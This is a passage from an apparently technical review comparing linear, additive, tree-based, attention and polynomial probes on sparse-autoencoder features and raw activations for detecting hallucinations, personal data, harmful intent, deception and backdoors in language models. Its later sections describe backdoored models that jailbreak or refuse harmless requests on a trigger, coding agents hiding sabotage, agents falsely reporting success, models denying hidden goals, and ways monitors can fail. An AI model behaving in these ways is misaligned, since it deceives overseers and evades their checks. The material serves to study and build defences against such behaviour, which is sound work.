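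Xiong and colleagues conclude that SAE features affect the prediction nonlinearly but additively. Selecting features by mutual information may have contributed to this result, because it favours features that are predictive on their own, whatever the shape of the relationship. For example, a feature that signals an unsupported answer only at medium strength would rank highly, and a GAM could use it, but a linear head could not. The selection also tends to drop features that matter only in combination, so the remaining 1,000 are close to ideal for a GAM. The project page, *RAGLens* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026), describes the GAM more modestly, as a good balance between performance and transparency.

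We also don't know whether the GAM would keep its lead under distribution shift, because the team published transfer results only for the GAM. After training on summaries, it had an AUC of 0.83 on question answering but 0.64 on structured data. After training on structured data, it scored 0.54 on summaries, close to random guessing. Without results for a linear head trained and tested in the same way, we can't tell whether these drops come from the GAM's curves or from differences between the tasks.

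The two studies are consistent if most of the useful nonlinearity is within single features. In that case, a GAM would also have captured most of XGBoost's gain on machine-written text. Dugan and colleagues have released their code and trained models, so testing this with depth-one XGBoost would take little extra work.

### Personal data in a working product

Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes the only one of the three comparisons that led to a deployment. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, and Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, was its client. Rakuten wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from messages to its AI agents before processing the messages further. Missing an item was worse than a false alarm, so the main measure was recall, the share of these items the probe finds.

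A separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B reads each message, and an SAE turns its activations at one layer into 32,768 features. The head then classifies every token as one of the four kinds of personal data or as none. Each row in this table is therefore a single token, without pooling, which gives the head many more rows per message and the exact position of each item.

Goodfire tried logistic regression, a random forest and XGBoost on both SAE features and raw activations. The random forest did best on the SAE features, and XGBoost did best on the raw activations. Goodfire doesn't report scores for the classifiers it rejected, so logistic regression may have lost by a lot or a little.

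To protect users' privacy, Goodfire trained all its probes on messages written by a language model and then tested them on real ones. The real messages varied more in format and length and contained a different mix of personal data. The SAE probe kept more of its recall on the real messages than the probes on raw activations did. Goodfire also tested a random forest on raw activations, to compare the two inputs using the same kind of classifier. This comparison does not show whether a random forest handles the shift better than logistic regression.

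A random forest might be less affected by features that work only on synthetic messages, because common versions let each split choose from only a random subset of the features. This spreads the forest's decisions over many features, whereas boosting and logistic regression can put more weight on a few strong ones. Goodfire would have to publish the recall of all three classifiers on real messages to show whether this happened.

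On a mixed English and Japanese test of finding personal data, the SAE probe had an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 96%, compared with 51% for prompting the same Llama model. A fine-tuned DeBERTa, a smaller language model, matched the SAE probe when only exact matches counted and beat it when partial matches counted too. Rakuten deployed the SAE probe, which Goodfire calls the first known use of SAEs for guardrails in a company's product. Goodfire has a commercial interest in the probe's success, though it does report the DeBERTa results. The deployment shows that a tree ensemble on SAE features can meet a company's requirements, but not that it beats a well-tuned linear head.

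### Studies with only one head

Most other SAE detectors use only one kind of head, so they don't show whether trees or linear classifiers work better. *HalluSAE* (2026) detects false statements with an L1 logistic regression on selected features from several layers. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) studies a speech recognition model that sometimes transcribes words nobody said. It fits logistic regression to all the SAE features of each layer, then uses the weights to pick features for steering the model away from such errors. Picking features for steering is a practical reason to prefer a linear head, because each weight has a sign and a size, whereas a feature in a tree ensemble can raise the score in one branch and lower it in another.

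*Qwen-Scope* (2026) uses an even simpler method to detect toxic text. It finds features that fire much more often on toxic examples than on clean ones and uses them to flag new texts without training a head. The aim is to trace every alarm to a feature, a layer and a token.

*Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) trained linear classifiers with an L1 penalty on SAE features and an L2 penalty on raw activations, but found no difference in performance when it changed the type of penalty. This seems to contradict the argument that L1 should need far fewer training rows when most columns are irrelevant. However, Tillman and Mossing had first cut the SAE features to about 1,000 by mean difference, which removes most of the irrelevant columns before the L1 penalty is applied.

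### Trees on other kinds of features

Two studies from 2026 compared similar classifiers on inputs other than SAE features. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) tests classifiers that detect attacks in AI agents' calls to external tools. A text-embedding model turns the content of each call into a vector, and mean and maximum pooling give 1,536 dense columns per example. On the RAS-Eval benchmark, logistic regression and the best graph neural network both had an AUC of 0.917. XGBoost and the random forest scored 6 to 8 points higher than both.

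This result and Goodfire's choice of XGBoost for raw activations both count against the prediction that trees should do worse than a linear probe on dense vectors. The rotation argument behind that prediction implies only that trees need more data on such inputs, so enough training rows could explain both results. The study of tool calls also used fixed settings for every head, and a better-chosen penalty might have helped logistic regression with that many columns.

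*CodeTD* (2026) detects errors in code written by language models, using statistics about the shape of the model's attention patterns. It compares XGBoost with logistic regression, a support vector classifier and a neural network. The researchers tuned the regularisation of logistic regression and the support vector classifier, but did not tune XGBoost. XGBoost performed strongly on average, but they credit the detector's success to the features rather than the choice of classifier. They preferred XGBoost partly because it took only about 30 seconds to train per fold, an advantage that would also apply to a table of selected SAE features.

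### What each comparison isolates

The ideal experiment would fit a linear head, a GAM and deeper trees to the same SAE features, tune them equally, and test them on in-distribution and shifted data. Each study below covers part of this experiment.

| Study | Comparison | What it isolates | What else could explain the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dugan and colleagues | Logistic regression and XGBoost on SAE features | Curves and interactions together, on familiar and shifted texts | The limit on contributing features; squared error; untuned trees |
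| Xiong and colleagues | Logistic regression and a GAM on the same 1,000 SAE features | Curves | Better protection against overfitting in the GAM |
| Xiong and colleagues | A GAM and XGBoost on the same SAE features | Interactions | Unknown settings for XGBoost; selection of features one at a time |
| Goodfire | Logistic regression, a random forest and XGBoost on SAE features | Which head ranked first, token by token | Unknown margins |
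| Tillman and Mossing | L1 and L2 penalties on a linear head | The type of penalty | Earlier selection of about 1,000 features |
| *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* | Logistic regression and tree ensembles on text embeddings | Nonlinearity in dense inputs | Fixed settings for every head |
| *CodeTD* | XGBoost and three other heads on attention statistics | The head, on hand-designed features | Uneven tuning |

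## Would a probe on the raw activations do as well?

A probe on the raw activations needs no SAE, so it takes less compute than a linear head on SAE features. Trees on SAE features are therefore worth using only if they beat this simpler probe as well as the linear head.

For a single token, the SAE can't add information, because its encoder computes every feature from the activation. It can at most make the information easier to learn from a limited number of examples, and in the largest test so far it usually didn't.

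### A test on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes/no classification tasks, such as picking out front-page headlines or judging whether one sentence follows from another. A few involve toxic or hateful text, but most have nothing to do with safety. They compared five heads on the raw activations of Gemma 2 9B: logistic regression, logistic regression on the main directions of variation, nearest neighbours, XGBoost and a small neural network. They tried up to ten settings per head, with XGBoost's trees two to five tests deep.

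Logistic regression was most often the best of the five. This fits the prediction that trees do worse than a linear probe on raw activations, at least with about 1,000 training texts.

To find out what SAE probes add, the team simulated a practitioner who fits every available probe, picks the one with the highest validation AUC, and uses it on the test data. They did this once with only the five raw-activation heads and once with SAE probes as extra options. Adding options can make the result worse. Suppose the best raw probe has an AUC of 0.91 on validation data and 0.90 on test data, while an SAE probe has 0.92 and 0.89. The practitioner would choose the SAE probe and lose 0.01 in test AUC.

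With balanced labels and plenty of data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test AUC fell slightly. The procedure may be a little unfair to SAE probes, since each extra option adds a chance of picking a probe that did well in validation only by luck. With 1,024 training texts, the validation set has about 205, so a measured AUC of 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.02. But when the team compared the best SAE probe with the best raw probe, the raw probe still did better on average.

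The team had expected SAE features to help more when the data were poor, so they also tested four harder conditions.

| Condition | What they changed | Average effect of SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training texts | No gain |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | No gain |
| Label noise | Up to half the training labels flipped | No gain |
| Distribution shift | Altered test texts for eight tasks | Worse than logistic regression on raw activations |

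For label noise and distribution shift, they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, because the validation data no longer resembled the test data. The first three results also held on a second model, Llama 3.1 8B. Under distribution shift, some of the features failed. One feature identified the phrase "living room" in English sentences almost perfectly, but its AUC dropped to 0.64 on French translations because it didn't fire on the French phrase.

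SAE features did help in one case of mislabelled data. In a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, a vote among three language models differed from about a quarter of the labels. On those sentences, a single SAE feature that fires on ungrammatical text matched the vote more often than a probe with 128 SAE features, which did better than logistic regression on the raw activations. A classifier with one input has little room to learn label errors, but a boosted model has much more, so this advantage might not carry over to trees.

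### The missing combination

The study doesn't rule out trees on SAE features, because all its SAE probes used logistic regression. It tested XGBoost only on the raw activations, which suit trees less well. The SAE probes also used at most 128 features each, and their scores were still rising with the number of features.

It is hard to say how much XGBoost would have added. Dugan and colleagues later found that it roughly halved the missed cases on texts from the training source but helped little on other texts. Halving the missed cases could turn some narrow defeats into wins under standard conditions, but Dugan and colleagues had about 600 times as many training texts.

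### Harmful intent under new jailbreaks

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), in a research update from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, made a similar comparison on a safety task: detecting harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, including requests hidden in jailbreaks. To make the task harder, they also added instructions that made harmful-looking prompts harmless, for instance by asking only how many words the text contained. They trained the probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from different datasets, with jailbreaks and harmless instructions that were not in the training data.

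A linear probe on the raw activations was nearly perfect on both familiar and shifted prompts. Linear probes on five or more SAE features were also nearly perfect on familiar prompts but did worse on shifted ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Part of the loss came from the SAEs' imperfect reconstruction, since a probe on the reconstructed activations did slightly worse than one on the originals.

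The team had expected the opposite. They assumed that harmful intent was a simple logical expression of basic concepts such as danger and violence, and that a probe using a few of these concepts would not fit accidental patterns in the training data. They fitted only linear heads, but a tree represents logical expressions naturally, so it might have closed the gap on shifted prompts. It could hardly have beaten the raw probe by much, because that probe made almost no errors.

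Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that the experiment is weak evidence about the quality of SAEs. He thinks it tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few understandable concepts, and even a perfect SAE might not give them that advantage. A member of the DeepMind team replied that it would have been acceptable for SAE probes to finish a close second, but that such a large gap suggests the SAE failed to find the right concepts. If Marks is right, better SAEs alone won't make SAE probes beat raw probes, and the case for trees has to be that they capture interactions a raw probe misses.

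The SAE was still useful for preparing the data. A feature that fired on question marks was among the best at separating the two classes, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. The team removed several such differences before training, which also helped the raw probe. A team can use an SAE this way once, during development, and then deploy a probe that doesn't need it.

*A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) reports the same trade-off for sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The SAE probe was less accurate than the raw probe but easier to interpret, because nearly all its weight was on a few features.

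### Results in favour of SAE features

Tillman and Mossing, at OpenAI, are more positive about SAE probes. They probed a version of GPT-4o for harassment, violence, incorrect answers to factual questions, and the sentiment of film reviews. Their SAE probes, which took the maximum of each feature over all tokens, generally beat linear probes on the raw activations. The exception was sentiment with little training data, probably because the last token already contains most of the information about sentiment and the other tokens add noise.

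A third method, called prompted probing, needed the fewest labels. It adds a question such as "Does the passage contain violence?" after the text, runs the model on the result, and fits a linear probe to the last token's raw activation. With plenty of labels, SAE probes did about as well as prompted probing. Under distribution shift, prompted probing matched or beat ordinary raw probes in all four tests, while SAE probes did worse than raw probes in two of them. Prompted probing requires the model to process the text again, but several monitoring questions can share most of that work.

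Tillman and Mossing therefore recommend SAE probes when there is no compute to spare for a second pass. But their raw probes either used only the last token or took the maximum of each activation entry over the text, and the second method is known to work badly. They didn't try a raw probe that learns how to combine tokens.

One of their side results suggests that such a probe could close the gap. Maxima of the SAE's values from before its activation function, which are linear in the raw activation, worked equally well. The benefit therefore seems to come mostly from taking the maximum along useful directions rather than from sparsity. An SAE finds such directions without labels, but a probe can also learn them from labelled texts.

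In *Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kuznetsov, Kushnareva and colleagues (2025) trained XGBoost to detect machine-written text from either SAE features or raw activations of Gemma 2 2B, and repeated this for every second layer. SAE features did better on texts like the training data and on two test sets that differed from it.

They tried only XGBoost, so this doesn't settle which head to use. The rotation argument implies that XGBoost will gain from SAE features, whereas logistic regression might have done just as well on the raw activations. The pooling also differed: they summed the SAE features over all tokens but averaged the raw activations. Unlike an average, a sum grows with the length of the text, so only the SAE table gave XGBoost direct information about length. If human and machine-written texts differ in length, part of the gain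 may come from that difference rather than from the SAE.

Goodfire's result points the same way: its SAE probe held up better on real messages than its raw probes.

### Stronger probes on raw activations

An attention probe learns which tokens to read. It has one set of weights, $\mathbf v$, that scores each token and another, $\mathbf q$, that decides how much each score counts:

$$s = b + \sum_t a_t\,(\mathbf v\cdot\mathbf x_t), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{\mathbf q\cdot\mathbf x_t}}{\sum_u e^{\mathbf q\cdot\mathbf x_u}}$$

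Here $\mathbf x_t$ is the raw activation at token $t$, and the shares $a_t$ add up to 1. The probe has only twice as many weights as a linear one, but it is not linear, because the activations also determine the shares. In the study by Kantamneni and colleagues, competition from this probe more than halved the win rate of max-pooled SAE probes.

Kramár and colleagues found that how a probe combines tokens matters a great deal in production. They trained probes for Gemini on short prompts and tested them on harmful requests hidden in long ones. A 100-token request in a 900,000-token prompt makes up about 0.01% of the tokens, so averaging scores over the whole prompt nearly erases its signal. Taking the maximum score preserves the signal but also picks up stray high scores. Their best probes therefore take attention-weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and use the highest one.

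| Classifier | Overall error | Attacks missed in long prompts | False alarms on ordinary long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over tokens | 6.18% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Linear, maximum of a running average | 8.63% | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Attention | 3.53% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention within windows, then maximum | 2.64% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 2.38% | 1.34% | 1.17% |
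| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a text monitor | 2.04% | 6.06% | 0.7% |

The overall error covers nine test sets and weights false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks. Training on long prompts produced the best probe in the table but took 22 times the resources of training on short ones. The attention probes also pass each activation through a small neural network first, so not all of their gain comes from better pooling, but the gap between the two linear probes on long prompts comes from pooling alone. If a comparison uses a good pooling method for SAE features and a poor one for raw activations, a reader could easily attribute that difference to the SAE.

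Reading more layers can also strengthen a raw probe. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a linear probe that joins the activations from every layer of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The probe scores each token as the model writes, and its training averages the scores over 16 tokens so that a spike on one token doesn't trigger an alarm. The loss also gives more weight to the tokens that look most harmful, because a conversation labeled harmful can still have a harmless opening.

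The all-layer probe let through about 1.4% of about 7,000 jailbreak attempts, and probes on fewer layers did worse. The all-layer probe did almost as well as a separate language model, a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5. The two made different mistakes, so averaging their scores worked better than using either alone.

Anthropic then tested a two-stage system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe screened all of it and passed 5.5% to the second model, and the combined system flagged 0.05% for refusal. In about 198,000 attempts to break the system, testers found one serious weakness. Neither Anthropic nor Google reports testing SAE features for these systems, so their use of raw activations isn't evidence that SAE features performed worse. The systems do show that probes on raw activations can meet the demands of a large service, so a method that also needs an SAE would need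 a clear advantage to justify adding it.

### How many labels does a raw probe need?

SAE features would be most valuable if probes on raw activations needed far more labels than a safety team can collect, but for some tasks these probes need few. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) found that 100 examples of each class were enough to fit a linear direction for harmful intent in 12 language models. Those tasks may be easy, however, because in many public safety datasets the words alone are enough to predict the label.

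Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, built six harder datasets from pairs of texts that differ only in the part that decides the label. They tested a linear probe on the last token and Anthropic's all-layer probe on 20 language models, with between 32 and a million labels. For the all-layer probe on true and false statements, this formula describes the error, defined as 1 minus the AUC:

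$$E(N,D) = E(N) + \bigl(0.5 - E(N)\bigr)\,\frac{B}{B + D\sqrt N}, \qquad E(N) = A\,N^{-\alpha}$$

$N$ is the size of the language model in billions of parameters, $D$ is the number of labels, and $E(N)$ is the error that remains with unlimited labels. For the Qwen2.5 models, $A$ is 0.15, $\alpha$ is 0.22 and $B$ is 3,400. With 1,000 labels, the formula predicts an AUC of about 0.68 for a model with 7 billion parameters and 0.82 for one with 72 billion. With 100,000 labels, the smaller model's AUC rises to about 0.90. Individual measurements differ from the formula by 0.03 on average and by more than 0.1 in the worst case.

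Raw probes are therefore likely to improve as language models grow, without any change to the probe. They also leave clear room for improvement on hard tasks with about 1,000 labels, where better features could help most. Wu and Wei didn't test SAE features, so nobody knows whether those would help. For now, a team with few labels can start with the last-token probe, which needs fewer labels to get close to its best performance. The all-layer probe performs better when labels are plentiful.

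### What the SAE costs

Nearly all the compute used to run an SAE probe goes to the encoder, and the amount depends on how many features the head uses. The table assumes a language model with 7 billion parameters and activations of length 3,584. Such a model does about 7 billion multiplications per token.

| Computation | Multiplications per token | Share of the model's own work |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, one layer | 3,584 | 0.00005% |
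| Linear probe, all 28 layers | 100,352 | 0.001% |
| Encoder, 128 selected features | 0.46 million | 0.007% |
| Encoder, 1,000 selected features | 3.6 million | 0.05% |
| Encoder, 16,384 features | 59 million | 0.8% |
| Encoder, 131,072 features | 470 million | 7% |
| Encoder, about 1 million features | 3.8 billion | 54% |

Memory follows the same pattern. *GateWatch* (2026) warns that SAE encoders can use a lot of graphics memory, especially when a detector reads several layers. The largest encoder in the table has 3.8 billion weights, which take up about 7.5 gigabytes at two bytes each. The weights for 1,000 selected features take up only about 7 megabytes.

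This saving depends on the SAE's activation function. With ReLU, each feature depends only on its own weighted sum, so a team can skip the features its probe doesn't use. An SAE that keeps only the $k$ largest values can't skip any, because it has to compute them all to find the largest. Tillman and Mossing solved this by replacing that rule after training with a fixed threshold that keeps the same number of features active on average. Their probes used 1,000 of about 512,000 features, or 0.2% of the encoder.

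Trees allow the same saving, since a trained ensemble needs only the features it splits on. The XGBoost model of Dugan and colleagues had at most 9,450 splits, so it used no more than 14% of its columns. A team that selects its features before training can reduce that share much further. The compute needed to run the probe is then no longer a strong argument against either trees or SAEs.

Training the SAE is harder to avoid. Tillman and Mossing trained theirs on 136 billion tokens and then on another 7.7 billion from chat conversations. A team using an open model such as Gemma 2 can download a public SAE, but a company with its own model has to train one and may have to update it whenever the model changes. A probe on the raw activations also needs retraining for each new model, but it has only a few thousand weights, or about a hundred thousand if it reads every layer.

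## Do nonlinear probes help detect deception, harmful intent and hazardous knowledge?

Nonlinear probes have so far brought small or inconsistent gains on all three targets, and no one seems to have published a test of boosted trees on SAE features for any of them. Of the two closest studies, one used a random forest on SAE features to detect backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger switches on, and the other fitted single decision trees to prompts about bioweapons. Other researchers tried quadratic probes, small neural networks, or a random forest on inputs that don't come from an SAE.

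### Deception along many linear directions

Linear probes already do well on some tests of deception. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained such probes on contrasting honest and deceptive instructions. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that these probes reached an AUC of 0.96 to 0.999 on new cases of strategic deception, which leaves a nonlinear probe almost no room to improve on them.

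Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, counted how many directions in the activations carry such a signal. They had language models argue for right or wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, and fitted logistic regression to the last token's activation to tell the two kinds of argument apart. Accuracy was near chance for models with 1.5 billion parameters, 70% to 80% for the larger ones, and above 90% for a larger model trained to reason. The team then removed the direction $\mathbf w$ that the classifier had found from every activation $\mathbf x$:

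$$\mathbf x' = \mathbf x - \frac{\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf x}{\|\mathbf w\|^2}\,\mathbf w$$

The old classifier can no longer separate the classes, because $\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf x'$ is always zero. The researchers fitted a new classifier to what was left, removed its direction too, and repeated this until accuracy fell to chance. That took about 20 rounds for a model with 3 billion parameters and nearly 100 for two of the larger models.

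A single linear probe can use many directions at once, because a sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. A signal spread over many directions can therefore still be linear. If an SAE turns those directions into 100 features that each add a little evidence, a linear head should do well, while a tree would need at least one split on each feature.

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors Can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) describes a linear head on SAE features. Its lie detector uses 1,598 features whose descriptions contain words such as "lie" or "deceit". Taking the maximum, minimum and mean of each feature over the response gives 4,794 columns. The minima are probably almost all zero, because a feature has to fire on every token to have a positive minimum. Logistic regression on these columns caught most lies at a false positive rate of 0.1%, but it needed a rate above 10% to catch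 99% of them. The hardest lies might involve interactions between features, or they might not activate any of the selected features, in which case no head on these columns could catch them.

### A quadratic probe on SAE features

The closest test of interactions for deception comes from Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*. They compared logistic regression with a quadratic probe, which adds a weight for each pair of inputs:

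$$s = b + \mathbf w\cdot\mathbf x + \mathbf x^\top W\mathbf x$$

The product of two SAE features is nonzero only when both fire. If the features are simply on or off, a quadratic probe can represent any interaction between two of them, as a tree of depth two can. This makes it a reasonable stand-in for shallow boosted trees, but it can't learn thresholds, and the low-rank form of $W$ that the team used prevents it from setting the weight for each pair independently.

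They trained the probes on 1,000 examples from DolusChat, a dataset of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, and tested them on four kinds of lie from another benchmark. The table shows AUCs for Gemma 2 27B, first for logistic regression and then for the quadratic probe. The SAE had 131,072 features.

| Lie in the test set | Raw activations | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| False claims about itself, such as being human | 0.67 → 0.69 | 0.67 → 0.66 |
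| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.51 → 0.48 | 0.46 → 0.43 |
| Choosing wrong answers in a harmful context | 0.48 → 0.51 | 0.48 → 0.52 |
| Denying that it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.35 → 0.54 | 0.31 → 0.48 |

The quadratic probe's average gain of 0.04 on SAE features comes entirely from the last row, where logistic regression was usually wrong and the quadratic probe was no better than guessing. The two probes had the same average on the other three rows. On the raw activations of a second model, Mistral Small 3.1, the quadratic probe did worse than logistic regression, with an average AUC of 0.42 against 0.47.

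These results don't rule out useful interactions. With 1,000 training examples and 131,072 columns, most pairs of features probably fired together too rarely for any model to learn from them. Moustafa and colleagues also didn't test whether the differences were larger than chance would produce.

The training data seem to have mattered more than the head. The team also fitted logistic regression to half of each test set and scored it on the other half, using the activation after a follow-up question about whether the last response was deceptive. On Mistral's deeper layer, this probe had AUCs of 1.00, 1.00, 0.82 and 0.95. Quirks of each dataset may explain some of this performance, but the results suggest that a linear head can detect these lies when trained on the right kind of examples.

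Training on the wrong examples can reverse a probe's scores. Mistral's logistic probe for the last kind of lie had an AUC of 0.13, so flipping its scores would have given 0.87. *The Truth Was Never Gone* describes a similar reversal. When a model answers honestly, the true answer and the answer it gives are the same, so a probe can learn either one. If it learns the answer given, its predictions will be wrong when the model lies. Probes fitted only to contexts where the model complied scored near zero on lies, but probes fitted to both compliant and deceptive contexts reached an AUC of 1.000 at the final layer.

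### Did the model mean to deceive?

Doubtful labels limit every head. Suppose a random share $\varepsilon$ of the labels is wrong in both classes, and a perfect detector gives all lies one score and all honest texts a lower one. For a random pair of texts with different labels, the detector's order agrees with the labels if both are right, disagrees if both are wrong, and ties if one is wrong. Its measured AUC is therefore

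$$(1-\varepsilon)^2 + \tfrac12\cdot 2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon) = 1-\varepsilon$$

With 10% of labels wrong, even this perfect detector scores 0.90, and replacing logistic regression with XGBoost can't raise that limit.

Systematic errors can have the opposite effect and make a probe look too good. Boxo and colleagues doubt that their own dataset captures true deception, because the prompts explicitly asked for incorrect arguments. A probe could score highly on it by detecting that the model is defending an assigned wrong answer. A flexible head can learn more of these shortcuts than a linear one, so if trees score higher on such labels, they may only be better at detecting the shortcuts.

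In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) avoid the question of intent by labelling "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes to be false. They count a model as believing something if the context clearly supports it, if the model states it once researchers remove the pressure to lie, or if training instilled it. For example, an agent that reports success after a tool has returned an error states a knowing falsehood under the first condition. This definition leaves out statements that are true but misleading.

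Their dataset has 163,016 transcripts, all with the first kind of evidence or with well-known facts. Based on another AI model's judgments, they estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong. If those errors are random, they lower the highest possible AUC by less than 0.01.

All their probes read raw activations. The best ones detected hidden sabotage by coding agents with AUCs of 0.987 and 0.980 on two benchmarks, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the strongest text monitors that could see only the agents' actions. One probe, a small transformer, was also tested on two models with different hidden goals. Both models denied having a goal that only one of them had, and the probe could tell the lie from the honest denial. With the reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, but the probe separated them with an AUC of 0.995.

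More capable probes did better on the sabotage task, but this is weak evidence that nonlinearity helps. The linear probe and a small neural network used only the last token at each layer, whereas the two larger probes combined many tokens. The larger probes' gains may therefore come partly from pooling tokens.

### Where a nonlinear probe clearly won

Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, found a clearer advantage for a nonlinear head. They studied factual correctness, which differs from deception because a model can be wrong without deceiving. They added "True" or "False" after a language model's own answer and trained probes on the activation at that word to predict whether the word correctly judged the answer.

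| | "True" added | "False" added |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Right verdict | Wrong verdict |
| Incorrect answer | Wrong verdict | Right verdict |

This is the balanced sign reversal that an additive model can't fit, because neither the correctness of the answer nor the added word predicts the label on its own. The team chose this design so that a probe couldn't succeed by learning, for instance, that short answers are more often correct.

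A small neural network had AUCs of 0.76, 0.69 and 0.73 on three language models, compared with 0.71, 0.61 and 0.63 for the best linear probes. The linear probes did better than chance because the language model processes the added word after the answer, so its activation already contains part of the combination. On two other question sets, the neural network did better in five of six comparisons and lost the sixth, 0.57 to 0.67.

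So nonlinear probes helped when the label was defined as an interaction and they had at least 643,000 training examples. A deception monitor may face the same kind of interaction when it has to compare an agent's report with a tool's result, but a safety team is unlikely to have that many examples.

### A random forest that detects backdoors

In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) fitted a tree ensemble to SAE features to detect hidden behaviours. They planted backdoors in six language models. Depending on the backdoor, the trigger made the model comply with harmful requests, refuse harmless ones, give unsafe advice or misjudge the sentiment of a text, among other things. They labelled each prompt by whether it contained the trigger, so the labels were certain, but a triggered model doesn't necessarily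 lie.

The team ran the same triggered prompts through a model with the jailbreak backdoor and through a clean copy, and kept the ten features whose average activation differed most. They fitted a random forest and a support vector machine to those features, then applied both to the other backdoors without retraining. Each test had 100 prompts with the trigger and 100 without. The table shows AUCs averaged over six backdoors, including the jailbreak one.

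| Language model | Best single feature | Random forest | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

The forest did worse than the best single features on five of the six models and tied on the sixth, although Mahmoud and colleagues call both classifiers comparable to those features. On Llama, the forest was barely better than guessing. The comparison may be unfair to the forest. If the team chose the best feature separately for each test after seeing the scores, some of the feature's lead is due to luck.

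The results for individual backdoors suggest that the forest learned details that didn't generalize. It beat the best single feature in 3 of the 6 models on the jailbreak backdoor, but in only 4 of 30 cases on the other five backdoors.

The study also includes a small comparison between trees and a linear head, because the support vector machine was linear for the two larger Qwen models. It beat the forest in 8 of 12 cases, but the averages were close, at 0.65 and 0.64. The table had only ten columns, so this is weak evidence about what trees could find in a larger one. A monitoring team may also lack a clean copy of its model for selecting features.

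*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) argues that no head can solve the worst case, in which the trigger works like a pseudorandom function. Such a function is easy to compute with a secret key, but its outputs look like coin flips to any efficient algorithm without the key. A flexible probe could memorise its training examples, but predicting new ones would mean breaking the function. This applies to boosted trees as well as neural networks. According to the paper, nonlinear probes may still succeed where linear ones fail if the trigger is simpler. The backdoors that Mahmoud and colleagues planted are much simpler, since one SAE feature often detects them fairly well.

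### Harmful intent: adding terms to a linear probe

For harmful intent, the main evidence comes from raw activations. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, designed the quadratic probe that Moustafa and colleagues later applied to deception. Their full version, the truncated polynomial classifier, includes products of up to five inputs. Cut off at degree $n$, its score is

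$$s_n = b + \mathbf w\cdot\mathbf x + \sum_{k=2}^{n}\sum_{r=1}^{64}\lambda_{kr}\,(\mathbf u_{kr}\cdot\mathbf x)^k$$

Here $\mathbf x$ is the average raw activation over the prompt, each $\mathbf u_{kr}$ is a learned direction, and $\lambda_{kr}$ is its weight. Raising a weighted sum to a power produces the interactions. For example, $(x_1+x_2)^2$ equals $x_1^2 + 2x_1x_2 + x_2^2$, where the middle term depends on both inputs. This form also uses fewer weights than giving each pair of entries its own weight. An activation of length 3,584 has about 6.4 million pairs of entries, but 64 directions use about 229,000 weights.

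Training starts with an ordinary linear probe. The team then freezes it and fits degree-two terms to improve its predictions, then freezes those and adds the next degree, up to degree five. As in boosting, each new set of terms corrects the combined output of the earlier ones.

This order lets the monitor stop early. It computes the linear score first and adds the next degree only if the probability is between $\tau$ and $1-\tau$. Suppose $\tau$ is 0.1 and the linear part gives log-odds of 0.4, a probability of 60%. This is between 10% and 90%, so the monitor adds the degree-two terms. If they contribute 2.1, the log-odds rise to 2.5 and the probability to 92%, so the monitor stops. With a well-chosen $\tau$, stopping early often worked as well as always computing all five degrees, and it used not many more weights per prompt than a linear probe.

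The team trained the probes on about 69,000 prompts from WildGuardMix, a dataset with many adversarial prompts. The table shows F1 scores in percent, first for the linear probe and then for the polynomial probe.

| Language model | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.83 → 98.34 | 88.03 → 88.86 |
| Qwen3 30B | 95.77 → 97.62 | 85.53 → 85.57 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 97.37 → 98.13 | 86.70 → 88.05 |
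| Llama 3.2 3B | 95.10 → 97.18 | 83.24 → 84.48 |

The polynomial probe gained an average of 0.04 to 1.35 points on the test prompts, though its accuracy on some categories of harmful prompt rose by up to 10%. Both probes lost 9 to 13 points between validation and test, so changing the set of prompts affected performance about ten times as much as changing the probe.

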